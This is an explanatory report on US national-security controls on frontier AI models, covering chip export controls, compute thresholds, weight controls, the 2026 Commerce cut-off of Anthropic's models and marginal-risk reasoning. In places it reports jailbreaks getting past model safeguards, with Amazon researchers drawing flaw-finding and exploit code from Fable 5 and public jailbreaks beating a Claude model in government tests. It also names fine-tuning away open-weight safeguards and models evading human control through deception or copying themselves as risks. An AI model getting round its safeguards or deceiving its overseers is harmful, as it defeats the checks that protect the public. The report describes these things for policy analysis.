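# US AI competitiveness and national security controls on frontier models

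## The two aims and the ways a government can control an AI model

On June 9, 2026, the American company Anthropic released two AI models, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of selected partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order on June 30, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had used the time to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

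Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The two aims of US policy toward such models are to keep American AI companies ahead of China's and to prevent hostile states and criminals from using the models' capabilities. President Donald Trump addressed both in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, which he signed ten days before the cut-off. He wrote that advanced AI makes the nation stronger but also brings "new national security considerations". In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its briefing for Congress on the order, the Congressional Research Service called the balance between innovation and security a central tension in US debates about AI.

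Trump openly ranks outpacing China and preserving the economic gains from AI above the public's worries about the technology, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). In autumn 2026 he also changed the technology's official name, and federal agencies now write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term has the same legal definition as the old one until Congress receives a proposal for another, according to Gulf News's *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*.

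### Why officials want a lead, and what they fear

The administration's main economic argument is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards", according to the White House's *AI Action Plan*, and will collect the economic and security benefits. The reasoning is that businesses and governments build their own systems on top of the models they adopt, and then find it costly to switch.

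The military argument is more direct. In May 2026 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, signed agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A third argument is about defence against hackers. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so a country whose engineers get the strongest model first has some time to fix flaws before attackers catch up. Trump's June order accordingly directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools.

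Some people who want AI development to go more slowly also want a large lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. Qian quotes this argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and then questions it. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, draws the opposite conclusion from the same worry. "The risk of not being first is high," he said in an interview that The News International cited in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*.

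Fear that models will be used for hacking has driven most of the recent policy. Anthropic said in June that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Biological weapons are the next concern. Between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed models whose expertise in biology often exceeded that of human experts. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) point out in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that the same knowledge could help a laboratory find a therapy or help someone do harm. Officials also worry about chemical weapons and about foreign armies and intelligence services using American models. The June order covers only hacking, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside its definitions.

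### Three routes to a model's abilities

The simplest way to gain access to a model's abilities is to become a customer. Most American frontier models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the model on its own or a cloud company's computers and users access it over the internet. The developer's safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. To get past them, a customer needs a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to do what the safeguards should prevent. Anthropic acknowledges that it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks, so it aims to make them narrow or expensive and to catch the people who use them.

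A second route is to steal or copy the model. A thief would want the model weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, because whoever holds them can run the model without its developer and remove the safeguards. Another developer can also copy part of a model's ability without a break-in through distillation, which means sending the model a very large number of questions and training a new model on the answers. Distillation starts from an ordinary customer account, so it belongs partly to the first route, but it produces a separate model that the original developer cannot switch off.

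The third route is to download an open-weight model, whose developer has released its weights for anyone to copy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall such a model after release, and that users can get round its built-in safeguards by jailbreaking it or by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples of their own.

### Where a government can act

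The oldest current control is on chips. An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before a product, software or technology goes to a foreign place or person. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies such rules to the chips that train and run AI models, sorting them partly by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. Chip controls make it harder for a rival to train its own frontier model, or to run a stolen or downloaded one for millions of users. They do not stop a customer from using a model over the internet, and they do little to stop a small group from running downloaded weights on modest hardware. Commerce can also grant licences. By May 11, 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November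 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

A Chinese developer that cannot import a chip can get around chip controls by renting time on one in a data centre in another country. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on this practice on November 16, 2026. Controls on renting support the chip controls and have the same limits, since they affect people who want to train or run models at scale but not ordinary customers.

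Controls on weights address theft and transfer. A licence requirement can stop a company from sending its weights to a foreign buyer or a foreign data centre. It cannot stop theft, which in practice has to be prevented through vetted staff, hardened data centres, and help from government experts. There is currently no general licence rule for weights. The Biden administration wrote one and Trump's BIS rescinded it in May 2025, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. The export regulations also exempt software that is already in wide circulation. Guarding the weights does not prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers.

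In June, Commerce tried to control access to models with an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence, without issuing a public rule. The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States, because the law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export, known as a deemed export. Such an order stops foreigners from using a model as customers, which also prevents most distillation, but it does not stop theft or the use of open-weight models. Its legal basis is uncertain because a person who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights or the code. A contributor to *Harvard Law Review* thought it a considerable stretch to call that a release of technology. Developers can also limit access voluntarily by offering a new model first to trusted partners, organisations that may use it before its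 general release so that they can fix their systems.

No one can keep an open-weight model from the public after its release, because the developer no longer controls it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls then work only at certain chokepoints. For closed models, a check before release gives officials time to test the safeguards before customers get access. Trump's June order sets up such a check for any "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. Developers may give the government up to 30 days with the model before trusted partners get it, but they may also decline, since the order rules out using this scheme to create mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service lists refusal among the possible gaps, along with a definition that is too narrow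 and a review that is too short. Foreign developers have little reason to take part, and someone could still steal a model from its server during the review.

Criminal law punishes misuse after it happens. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritize the statutes on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud when someone uses AI to break into a computer. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review read this as a choice to reserve enforcement for bad actors and spare developers the cost of compliance. Prosecution closes none of the three routes, but unlike the other controls, it applies whichever model the hacker used, including a Chinese one he downloaded. It does very little against a foreign intelligence officer who never enters the United States.

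### Where the aims conflict and where they agree

A review before release delays a company's sales, and a cut-off loses it customers. Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the government's standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so. But the June order also took Mythos 5 away from partners who were using it to find and repair flaws, so for part of those 18 days the government weakened the defenders it wanted to help.

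Customers can also go elsewhere. NCUSCR, a nonprofit concerned with US-China relations, noted that the Chinese firms Z.ai and Moonshot released strong open models at almost the same time as the June cut-off. A commentator in Just Security argues against shutting down American open-weight development, because most governments, universities and start-ups will never build a frontier model and will adapt Chinese open models if the American ones disappear. Contributors to Lawfare go further and reject the idea that denying its best models to rivals keeps the United States ahead. How many users would switch depends on how closely foreign models match American ones. These arguments also show a tension within the first aim, since setting the world's standards requires as many foreign users as possible, while having the strongest defensive tools first requires holding the best models back for a while.

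The two aims overlap most clearly in preventing theft. Stolen weights give a rival company the benefit of years of American work and a hostile agency a model without safeguards, so any measure that protects weights or hinders distillation serves both aims. Denying chips to Chinese developers mostly serves both too, since it slows competitors and limits what a hostile state can run, but chipmakers oppose it. After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, according to Lau and colleagues.

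### Marginal risk

Whether a restriction is worth its drawbacks depends on marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. Suppose a model reads a web server's code and finds five flaws. If a free model finds the same five, a criminal denied access to the first model can break in just as easily, so its marginal risk is close to zero. If only the first model can also combine the flaws into a working attack, its marginal risk comes from that added ability.

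Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic defended the model by testing weaker models on the same task. Several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. These tests are good evidence that weaker models could match what the Amazon researchers extracted. They are weaker evidence about what a more persistent attacker might have extracted with the same method, and they were run by the company whose product was at stake.

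Marginal risk also depends on timing. Each strong open-weight release expands what everyone can already do, which lowers the marginal risk of the next model even if the total danger has grown. Many releases that each add only a little risk could therefore all pass a marginal-risk test.

### The agencies

Several parts of the government share this work. The list below is based on *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. The last entry is newer and is not from the guide.

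- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, runs export controls on civilian technology. Trump's June 2 order gave it no task, yet ten days later Commerce used the bureau's licensing rules against Fable 5.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in Commerce, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Until June 2025 it was the US AI Safety Institute.
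- The National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, has a director who decides which models count as covered frontier models. Its AI Security Center helps companies protect their technology against theft and distillation.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure. It had lost about a third of its staff in the year to June.
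- The Treasury, a newcomer to AI policy, leads the clearinghouse through which agencies and companies are to share and repair software flaws.
- The White House Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles, reportedly pushed for a voluntary scheme in the June order.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly drafted much of that order.
- The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises on the classified hacking tests.
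- The National Security Council, the president's usual forum for security policy, has no role in the order. The National Security Advisor reviews some of the work under a companion memorandum on military and intelligence use of AI.
- The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October 2026, coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and the public. Clayton and three other officials lead it and report to Trump and Wiles.

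## 2022 to January 2025: limits on chips, reports on models, and the first export control on weights

The Biden administration first restricted chips, which officials can count and customs officers can stop at a port. In late August 2022 BIS sent is-informed letters to Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers of AI chips, saying they now needed a licence to sell their most powerful chips to China or Russia. Nvidia warned investors that about $400 million of sales in that quarter was at risk. BIS followed with a public rule on October 7.

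### How BIS drew the line on chips

Under the October rule, a chip needed a licence for export to China if it met two thresholds. Its score, the trillions of operations it could perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. That speed matters because developers train frontier models on thousands of chips that must constantly pass results to one another. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it only just met both thresholds. Its successor, the H100, scored about 15,800.

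BIS also restricted machines for making advanced chips and required Americans to get a licence before helping China's most advanced chip factories. Its rules covered some chips made abroad with American technology, since a Chinese company could otherwise have ordered comparable ones from Taiwan.

BIS justified the rule on military and human rights grounds, saying China was using advanced computing to design weapons, speed up military planning and watch its own population. The rule also applied to civilian buyers because officials thought they could not keep chips sold to a Chinese internet company from reaching the Chinese army. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason in a speech that September. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but in technologies such as advanced chips "we must maintain as large of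 a lead as possible".

Nvidia redesigned its products to fit the rule. Its A800 and H800 had nearly the same computing power as the A100 and H100, but their links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could sell them to China without a licence. BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the test on links. It kept the 4,800 threshold, now called total processing performance, and added a measure of computing power per square millimetre of chip to stop companies from getting around the threshold by selling clusters of small, dense chips. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries from which chips might reach China, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated.

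Nvidia then built the H20, with a score of 2,368, just under a lower threshold of 2,400. The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training, but it could read data from memory faster, which helps when a company runs a finished model for many users. The chip rules did not take memory into account. In December 2024 BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and added 140 companies and other organisations to its trade blacklist.

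The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that same month that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the 2023 rule. V3 is therefore better evidence for the view that the 2022 threshold was in the wrong place than for critics' view that the controls had failed.

### Executive Order 14110 and the duty to report

Chip controls gave officials no information about what American companies were training. To get that information, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023. The order directed the Commerce Secretary to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model".

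The order's definition of that term covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples: substantially helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful hacking, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

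A company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights, and how it protected the training process and the weights from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the government issued guidance on these tests, the company had to include results from any it had done on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, and on whether a model could copy itself. A company that filed these reports could still train and release any model.

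A model's abilities can't be measured before it exists, so Biden added a test that companies could apply in advance. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

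The legal basis for the reports was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It lets him demand information from companies about what the country can produce. Biden tied the reports to that purpose by calling them necessary to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". This was a plausible use of the law to collect information, but the law gave him no obvious power to approve or forbid a model.

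Biden used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions, to regulate cloud companies. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring these companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model with potential hacking ability on their servers, and to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. Commerce proposed the rules in January 2024 but had not completed them when Biden left office.

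In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule requiring the reports on models every quarter, but it never took effect. The Republican platform had promised in July to repeal Biden's executive order on AI as a hindrance to innovation, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

### What 10^26 operations means

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. The threshold therefore equals

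10^26 ÷ 10^15 = 10^11 seconds of work for one chip,

or about 1.16 million chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. Real training runs are slower, because chips wait for data and sometimes fail. If they reach 40 per cent of their peak speed, the threshold takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A company with 10,000 H100s would need some 290 days to reach it, and a company with 100,000 would need 29. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $139 million.

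Biden's order set the threshold for computing clusters at 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. The threshold for biological models was 10^23 operations, one-thousandth of the general one. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 H100s would cross it in about three days.

In October 2023 the order's general threshold was higher than the computation used to train any known model, so it was aimed at the next generation. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The order counts "integer or floating-point operations" without giving their size in bits. This was a weakness from the start, because the same chip performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

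### Open weights, voluntary tests and a secret-testing plan

Biden also asked for advice on open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy, replied in July 2024. It recommended that the government leave open weights unrestricted for the time being, while collecting evidence on the risks, testing models against agreed indicators, and keeping the ability to act if the evidence changed.

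NTIA reached this view by assessing marginal risk, the danger that open-weight models add beyond that of closed models and existing tools. It weighed this risk against benefits such as research, competition and access for small companies, and found the evidence too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. A week earlier, Meta had released Llama 3.1, an open-weight model trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the reporting threshold. The advice therefore covered models that were strong for their time but well short of those that worried officials most. Because nobody can recall open weights, restrictions adopted after a period of monitoring could apply only to later releases.

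The government obtained access to closed models by agreement. On August 29, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) after Biden's order, signed memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure dangerous abilities and reduce the risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. The companies took part voluntarily, and the institute had no power to delay a release.

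In November 2024 the American and British institutes published joint tests of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one result foreshadowed the dispute over Fable 5. The American testers found that jailbreaks that were already public got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. They tested only those safeguards, so the finding does not show how well Anthropic's other filters and monitoring worked. The government did not restrict the model in response.

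Biden's October 24, 2024 national security memorandum on AI made the institute the main government contact for companies that wanted their models tested. The institute was to seek early tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days, if companies cooperated. The National Security Agency was to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the Energy Department was to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. Biden also told intelligence agencies to help protect AI companies from foreign spying.

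The memorandum defined a frontier model by its performance on widely accepted tests, without a compute threshold. By late 2024 the government was therefore using two definitions. Companies had to report models based on how much computing power the models used, while officials chose which models to test based on what they could do.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before Biden left office, BIS combined controls on chips and model weights in one worldwide scheme. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, took legal effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explained that the rule required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world. Exceptions depended mainly on where the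 buyer had its headquarters. Lawyers and journalists called the resulting groups of countries tiers 1, 2 and 3.

| Group | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of covered closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close allies (tier 1) | 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan | No cap, and usually no individual licence | Usually no individual licence, if security conditions are met |
| Middle group (tier 2) | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | National cap, with several ways to obtain more | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
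| Embargoed countries (tier 3) | China, Russia, Iran and others under US arms embargoes, plus Macau | Licence needed, refusal presumed | Licence needed, refusal presumed |

The caps on the middle group used total processing performance, the same unit as the earlier chip rules. Each country could receive 790 million units between 2025 and 2027. That equals 50,000 H100s, at about 15,800 units each, or half the number in a cluster at Biden's reporting threshold. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its allowance.

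Companies could obtain chips outside the national cap in several ways:

- A buyer could order up to 26.9 million units a year, about 1,700 H100s, without using any of its country's allowance. BIS meant this for universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses.
- A company from the middle group could apply for approval as a trusted data-centre operator. It had to meet security standards and could then build up to about 320,000 H100s' worth of capacity in a country by the end of 2027.
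- A cloud company from the United States or a close ally could apply for a single approval covering many countries. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country of the middle group. An American company also had to keep at least half at home.

BIS set these percentages so that other countries could have data centres large enough to run AI services, but the biggest clusters, where companies would train the next frontier models, would stay in the United States and a few allied countries.

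### Control 4E091 on model weights

A cap on chips does little good if a company can train a model in Texas and send the weights to a server in a country under the cap. BIS therefore added control 4E091 to its list of controlled goods, covering the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) describes it as the first export control on AI model weights.

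To decide whether it needed a licence, a company first added up the operations used to train the model. A model below 10^26 operations did not need one. Models with published weights were exempt however large they were, as were closed models less powerful than the strongest open-weight model. For any other model, the need for a licence depended on who would receive the weights and where. Companies from the United States and its close allies could generally pass weights to one another if they protected them, but for other recipients BIS would presume that licence applications should be refused.

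BIS exempted open weights partly because American export law does not cover published technology. It also judged, much as NTIA had, that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. The exemption for weaker closed models applies the idea of marginal risk, and it made the control depend on what other developers released. A strong open model from China could have let an American company export a closed model without the licence it had previously needed.

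The BIS control also covered weights that a foreign developer produced abroad with controlled American chips. A foreign customer who trained a model on servers in the United States and then took the weights home would be exporting them. The American cloud company could be guilty of aiding and abetting a violation, so it was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model and to apply for a licence if one was necessary, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Control 4E091 did not apply to a foreigner who typed questions into a chatbot, since no weights were transferred.

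### The arguments for and against the rule

BIS justified the control on weights by citing intelligence assessments that advanced models could support military operations, hacking and mass surveillance, and make it easier for non-experts to obtain weapons of mass destruction. It gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that supplies protocols and helps solve laboratory problems. BIS also argued that the same models would bring large benefits if approved users worked with them under secure conditions.

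The caps were also meant to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. The scale of that trade was uncertain but probably large. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025 and asked BIS to make it stricter in places, for example by lowering the number of chips a buyer could order without a licence. Anthropic buys large amounts of computing power and competes with foreign developers, so it had something to gain from the caps.

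Nvidia called the rule misguided and warned that it would weaken American competitiveness. Ken Glueck, an executive at the cloud company Oracle, wrote that a draft of the rule would shrink the global market for American chip companies by 80 per cent and hand it to the Chinese. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, accepted much of the security reasoning but objected to the middle group of countries. He argued that customers in Switzerland, Poland or India would not build on American technology if they could not count on getting more of it later.

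The European Commission objected that BIS had divided a single market in which goods move freely, since only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list of close allies. Poland, a NATO member that buys many American weapons, was in the same group as countries with no American alliance. The Commission also argued that selling chips to Europe was an opportunity for the United States and no risk to its security.

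Buyers in the middle group could have turned to China only if it had chips to sell, and in 2025 it had few. That June, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS under Trump, told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to Chinese companies. His estimate weakens Oracle's prediction for the first year or two. It is a weaker answer to Smith, because a country planning data centres for the next decade may care more about a supplier's reliability than about how many chips it can sell this year.

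### The decision not to enforce it

In January 2025 it was reasonable to expect the rule to survive in some form. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) told the law firm's clients that the concerns behind the rule would still motivate Trump's officials, and advised them to start preparing. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and Kessler had told enforcement officials not to enforce it.

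BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Kharon, a company that researches trade and sanctions risk, noted that BIS had adopted the industry's criticisms. On the same day, BIS warned companies about using Huawei's chips, about letting American chips train or run Chinese models, and about smuggling. The new administration thus still aimed to deny China computing power but dropped the system of caps for other countries.

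BIS promised a replacement for the Diffusion Rule but did not formally repeal the rule until November 19, 2026, when it also deleted 4E091, the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The control had stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for 18 months. Because BIS dropped the rule before the compliance date, nobody knows whether it would have slowed smuggling, kept weights in the United States or pushed buyers towards China.

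### How the 10^26 threshold aged

Both the reporting duty and control 4E091 assumed that the most dangerous models would also be the largest. In autumn 2024, that broadly fit the record. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI politics newsletter Transformer, pointed out that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most computing power. It argued that a threshold would therefore identify the few models that deserved scrutiny and spare small companies the cost of regulation. The article acknowledged that computing power was an imperfect guide to risk and suggested raising the threshold if the next generation of models proved harmless.

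Later evidence pointed towards lowering the threshold. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. Even if Commerce had enforced control 4E091, Anthropic could have exported the weights of most of its 2026 models without a licence.

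The threshold might still have covered the models that worried the government most. The disclosure's word "most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter on the same forum thought the Mythos and Fable models had probably used more than 10^26 operations. If so, the threshold would have covered the models at the centre of the June 2026 dispute but missed many of the strong models just below them.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that algorithmic improvements accounted for many recent gains in ability, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report from the Chinese technology site ITHome. Such progress can quickly weaken a fixed compute threshold. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations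 to train in October 2023 would take roughly 4.4 × 10^24 in October 2026. At the slow end of their estimate, a halving every 14 months, it would take about 1.7 × 10^25.

DeepSeek's V3 was already a warning in December 2024, when the company reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for its main training run. That is some 116,000 chip-days, or roughly a twenty-fifth of what the threshold requires under the earlier assumptions. The figure excludes earlier experiments, but so did Biden's order and control 4E091, which counted only the operations used to train a model.

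Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for regulating models from large developers. McCandlish said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He also wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up AI research. Trump's June order already defines covered models by their hacking ability, so it doesn't rely on a number that goes out of date, but officials can test for that ability only after the model exists.

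## 2025: removing rules to stay ahead of China

On January 23, 2025, three days after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed its replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He declared it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write a plan to achieve this. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with that policy. The new order put no duties on AI companies. It did not change the chip controls, since those rested on other laws.

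### DeepSeek's R1 and the Paris speech

On the day of Trump's inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It roughly matched o1, then OpenAI's best public model, on several tests of mathematics and programming. Within a week, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. On January 27, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Investors feared that developers would buy fewer chips if they could build strong models cheaply.

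Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. His reversal came before the panic over R1, but he had a better argument for it afterward. Supporters of chip controls also cited R1. Amodei argued that controls now mattered more, because cheaper training lets a developer get more out of every chip. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

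Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy at an AI summit in Paris on February 11. He told the other governments that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that restrictions would favour established companies. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

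When Vance talked about security, he mostly meant keeping American technology away from hostile governments. In a passage reproduced in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for spying, military purposes and propaganda, and that the administration would block such efforts "full stop".

### The argument of the AI Action Plan

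The administration set out its full reasoning in *America's AI Action Plan*, published on July 23, 2025. The plan starts from the claim that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. Officials used "ecosystem" to mean the whole chain of chips, models and applications, including what other countries build on American products. The claim is strongest for chips, because developers write their software for Nvidia's tools and would have to rewrite much of it for another maker's. It is weaker for models, because a business can often move its application from one model to another with modest work. The claim is therefore a better reason to sell chips and data centres abroad than to rush the release of any particular model.

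The White House then argued that regulation would slow American companies down, writing that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Its main example was Biden's order, which it said had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". That order had asked companies for reports and had not stopped any release, so the complaint was about rules that might have followed. The White House did not estimate how much time or money companies had lost to any existing rule. China had required companies since August 2023 to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, and DeepSeek still produced R1. Chinese models might have come sooner without that requirement, but a country can evidently regulate releases and remain a close competitor.

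If leading China in AI makes the US more secure, and rules shrink that lead, then rules are a security risk. The White House came close to saying this when it praised Trump for rescinding "the Biden Administration's dangerous actions". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, described the policy as treating AI dominance as the foundation of national security. Supporters of the policy also thought the earlier approach was wrong, and R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* called it "fear-based".

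However, the premises don't support such a broad conclusion. They justify removing a rule only if the rule's harm to the lead outweighs the protection it provides. A requirement to guard model weights, for example, might slow a company slightly and still preserve the lead. The White House partly accepted this. It wanted to withhold some AI funding from states with burdensome rules, but it also said that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. It did not explain how to distinguish burdensome rules from prudent ones.

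### What the plan kept

The White House kept much of Biden's agenda in its chapter on security. It said frontier models might soon create new risks in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it told CAISI to test the models together with their developers. It also gave a reason that fits the race with China, saying that because American models are ahead, their dangers are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. On this view, testing gives early warning even if the government never restricts a model.

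The plan did not specify what officials should do if a test showed that a model was dangerous. The tests were voluntary, and the White House proposed no power to delay a release.

The White House was stricter about biology. Any institution receiving federal research money would have to order its synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen sequences and customers. The White House wanted ways to enforce this and said that voluntary promises were not enough. Screening would put a barrier at the point where someone turns a model's advice into a physical organism, whichever model they had used. The rule would not cover laboratories abroad or those without federal money.

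On chips, the White House wanted tighter controls:

- Officials were to explore using features on advanced chips that reveal their location, so that they could detect smuggling.
- Commerce was to write new controls on components of chipmaking machines. Existing rules covered the major machines but left out many of their parts.
- The United States was to press its allies to adopt the same controls, with tariffs and its rules on foreign-made goods as possible penalties for those that refused.

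The White House also backed open-weight models, which it valued for academic research and for businesses and governments that cannot send sensitive data to an outside company. It reasoned that if such models became global standards, the country that made them would gain influence. It left the decision to release weights to each developer. The plan asked agencies to help companies protect their technology from theft while encouraging some of them to release their weights. These goals are compatible only as long as the released models are less dangerous than the protected ones, and the White House did not propose a way to check this.

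### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

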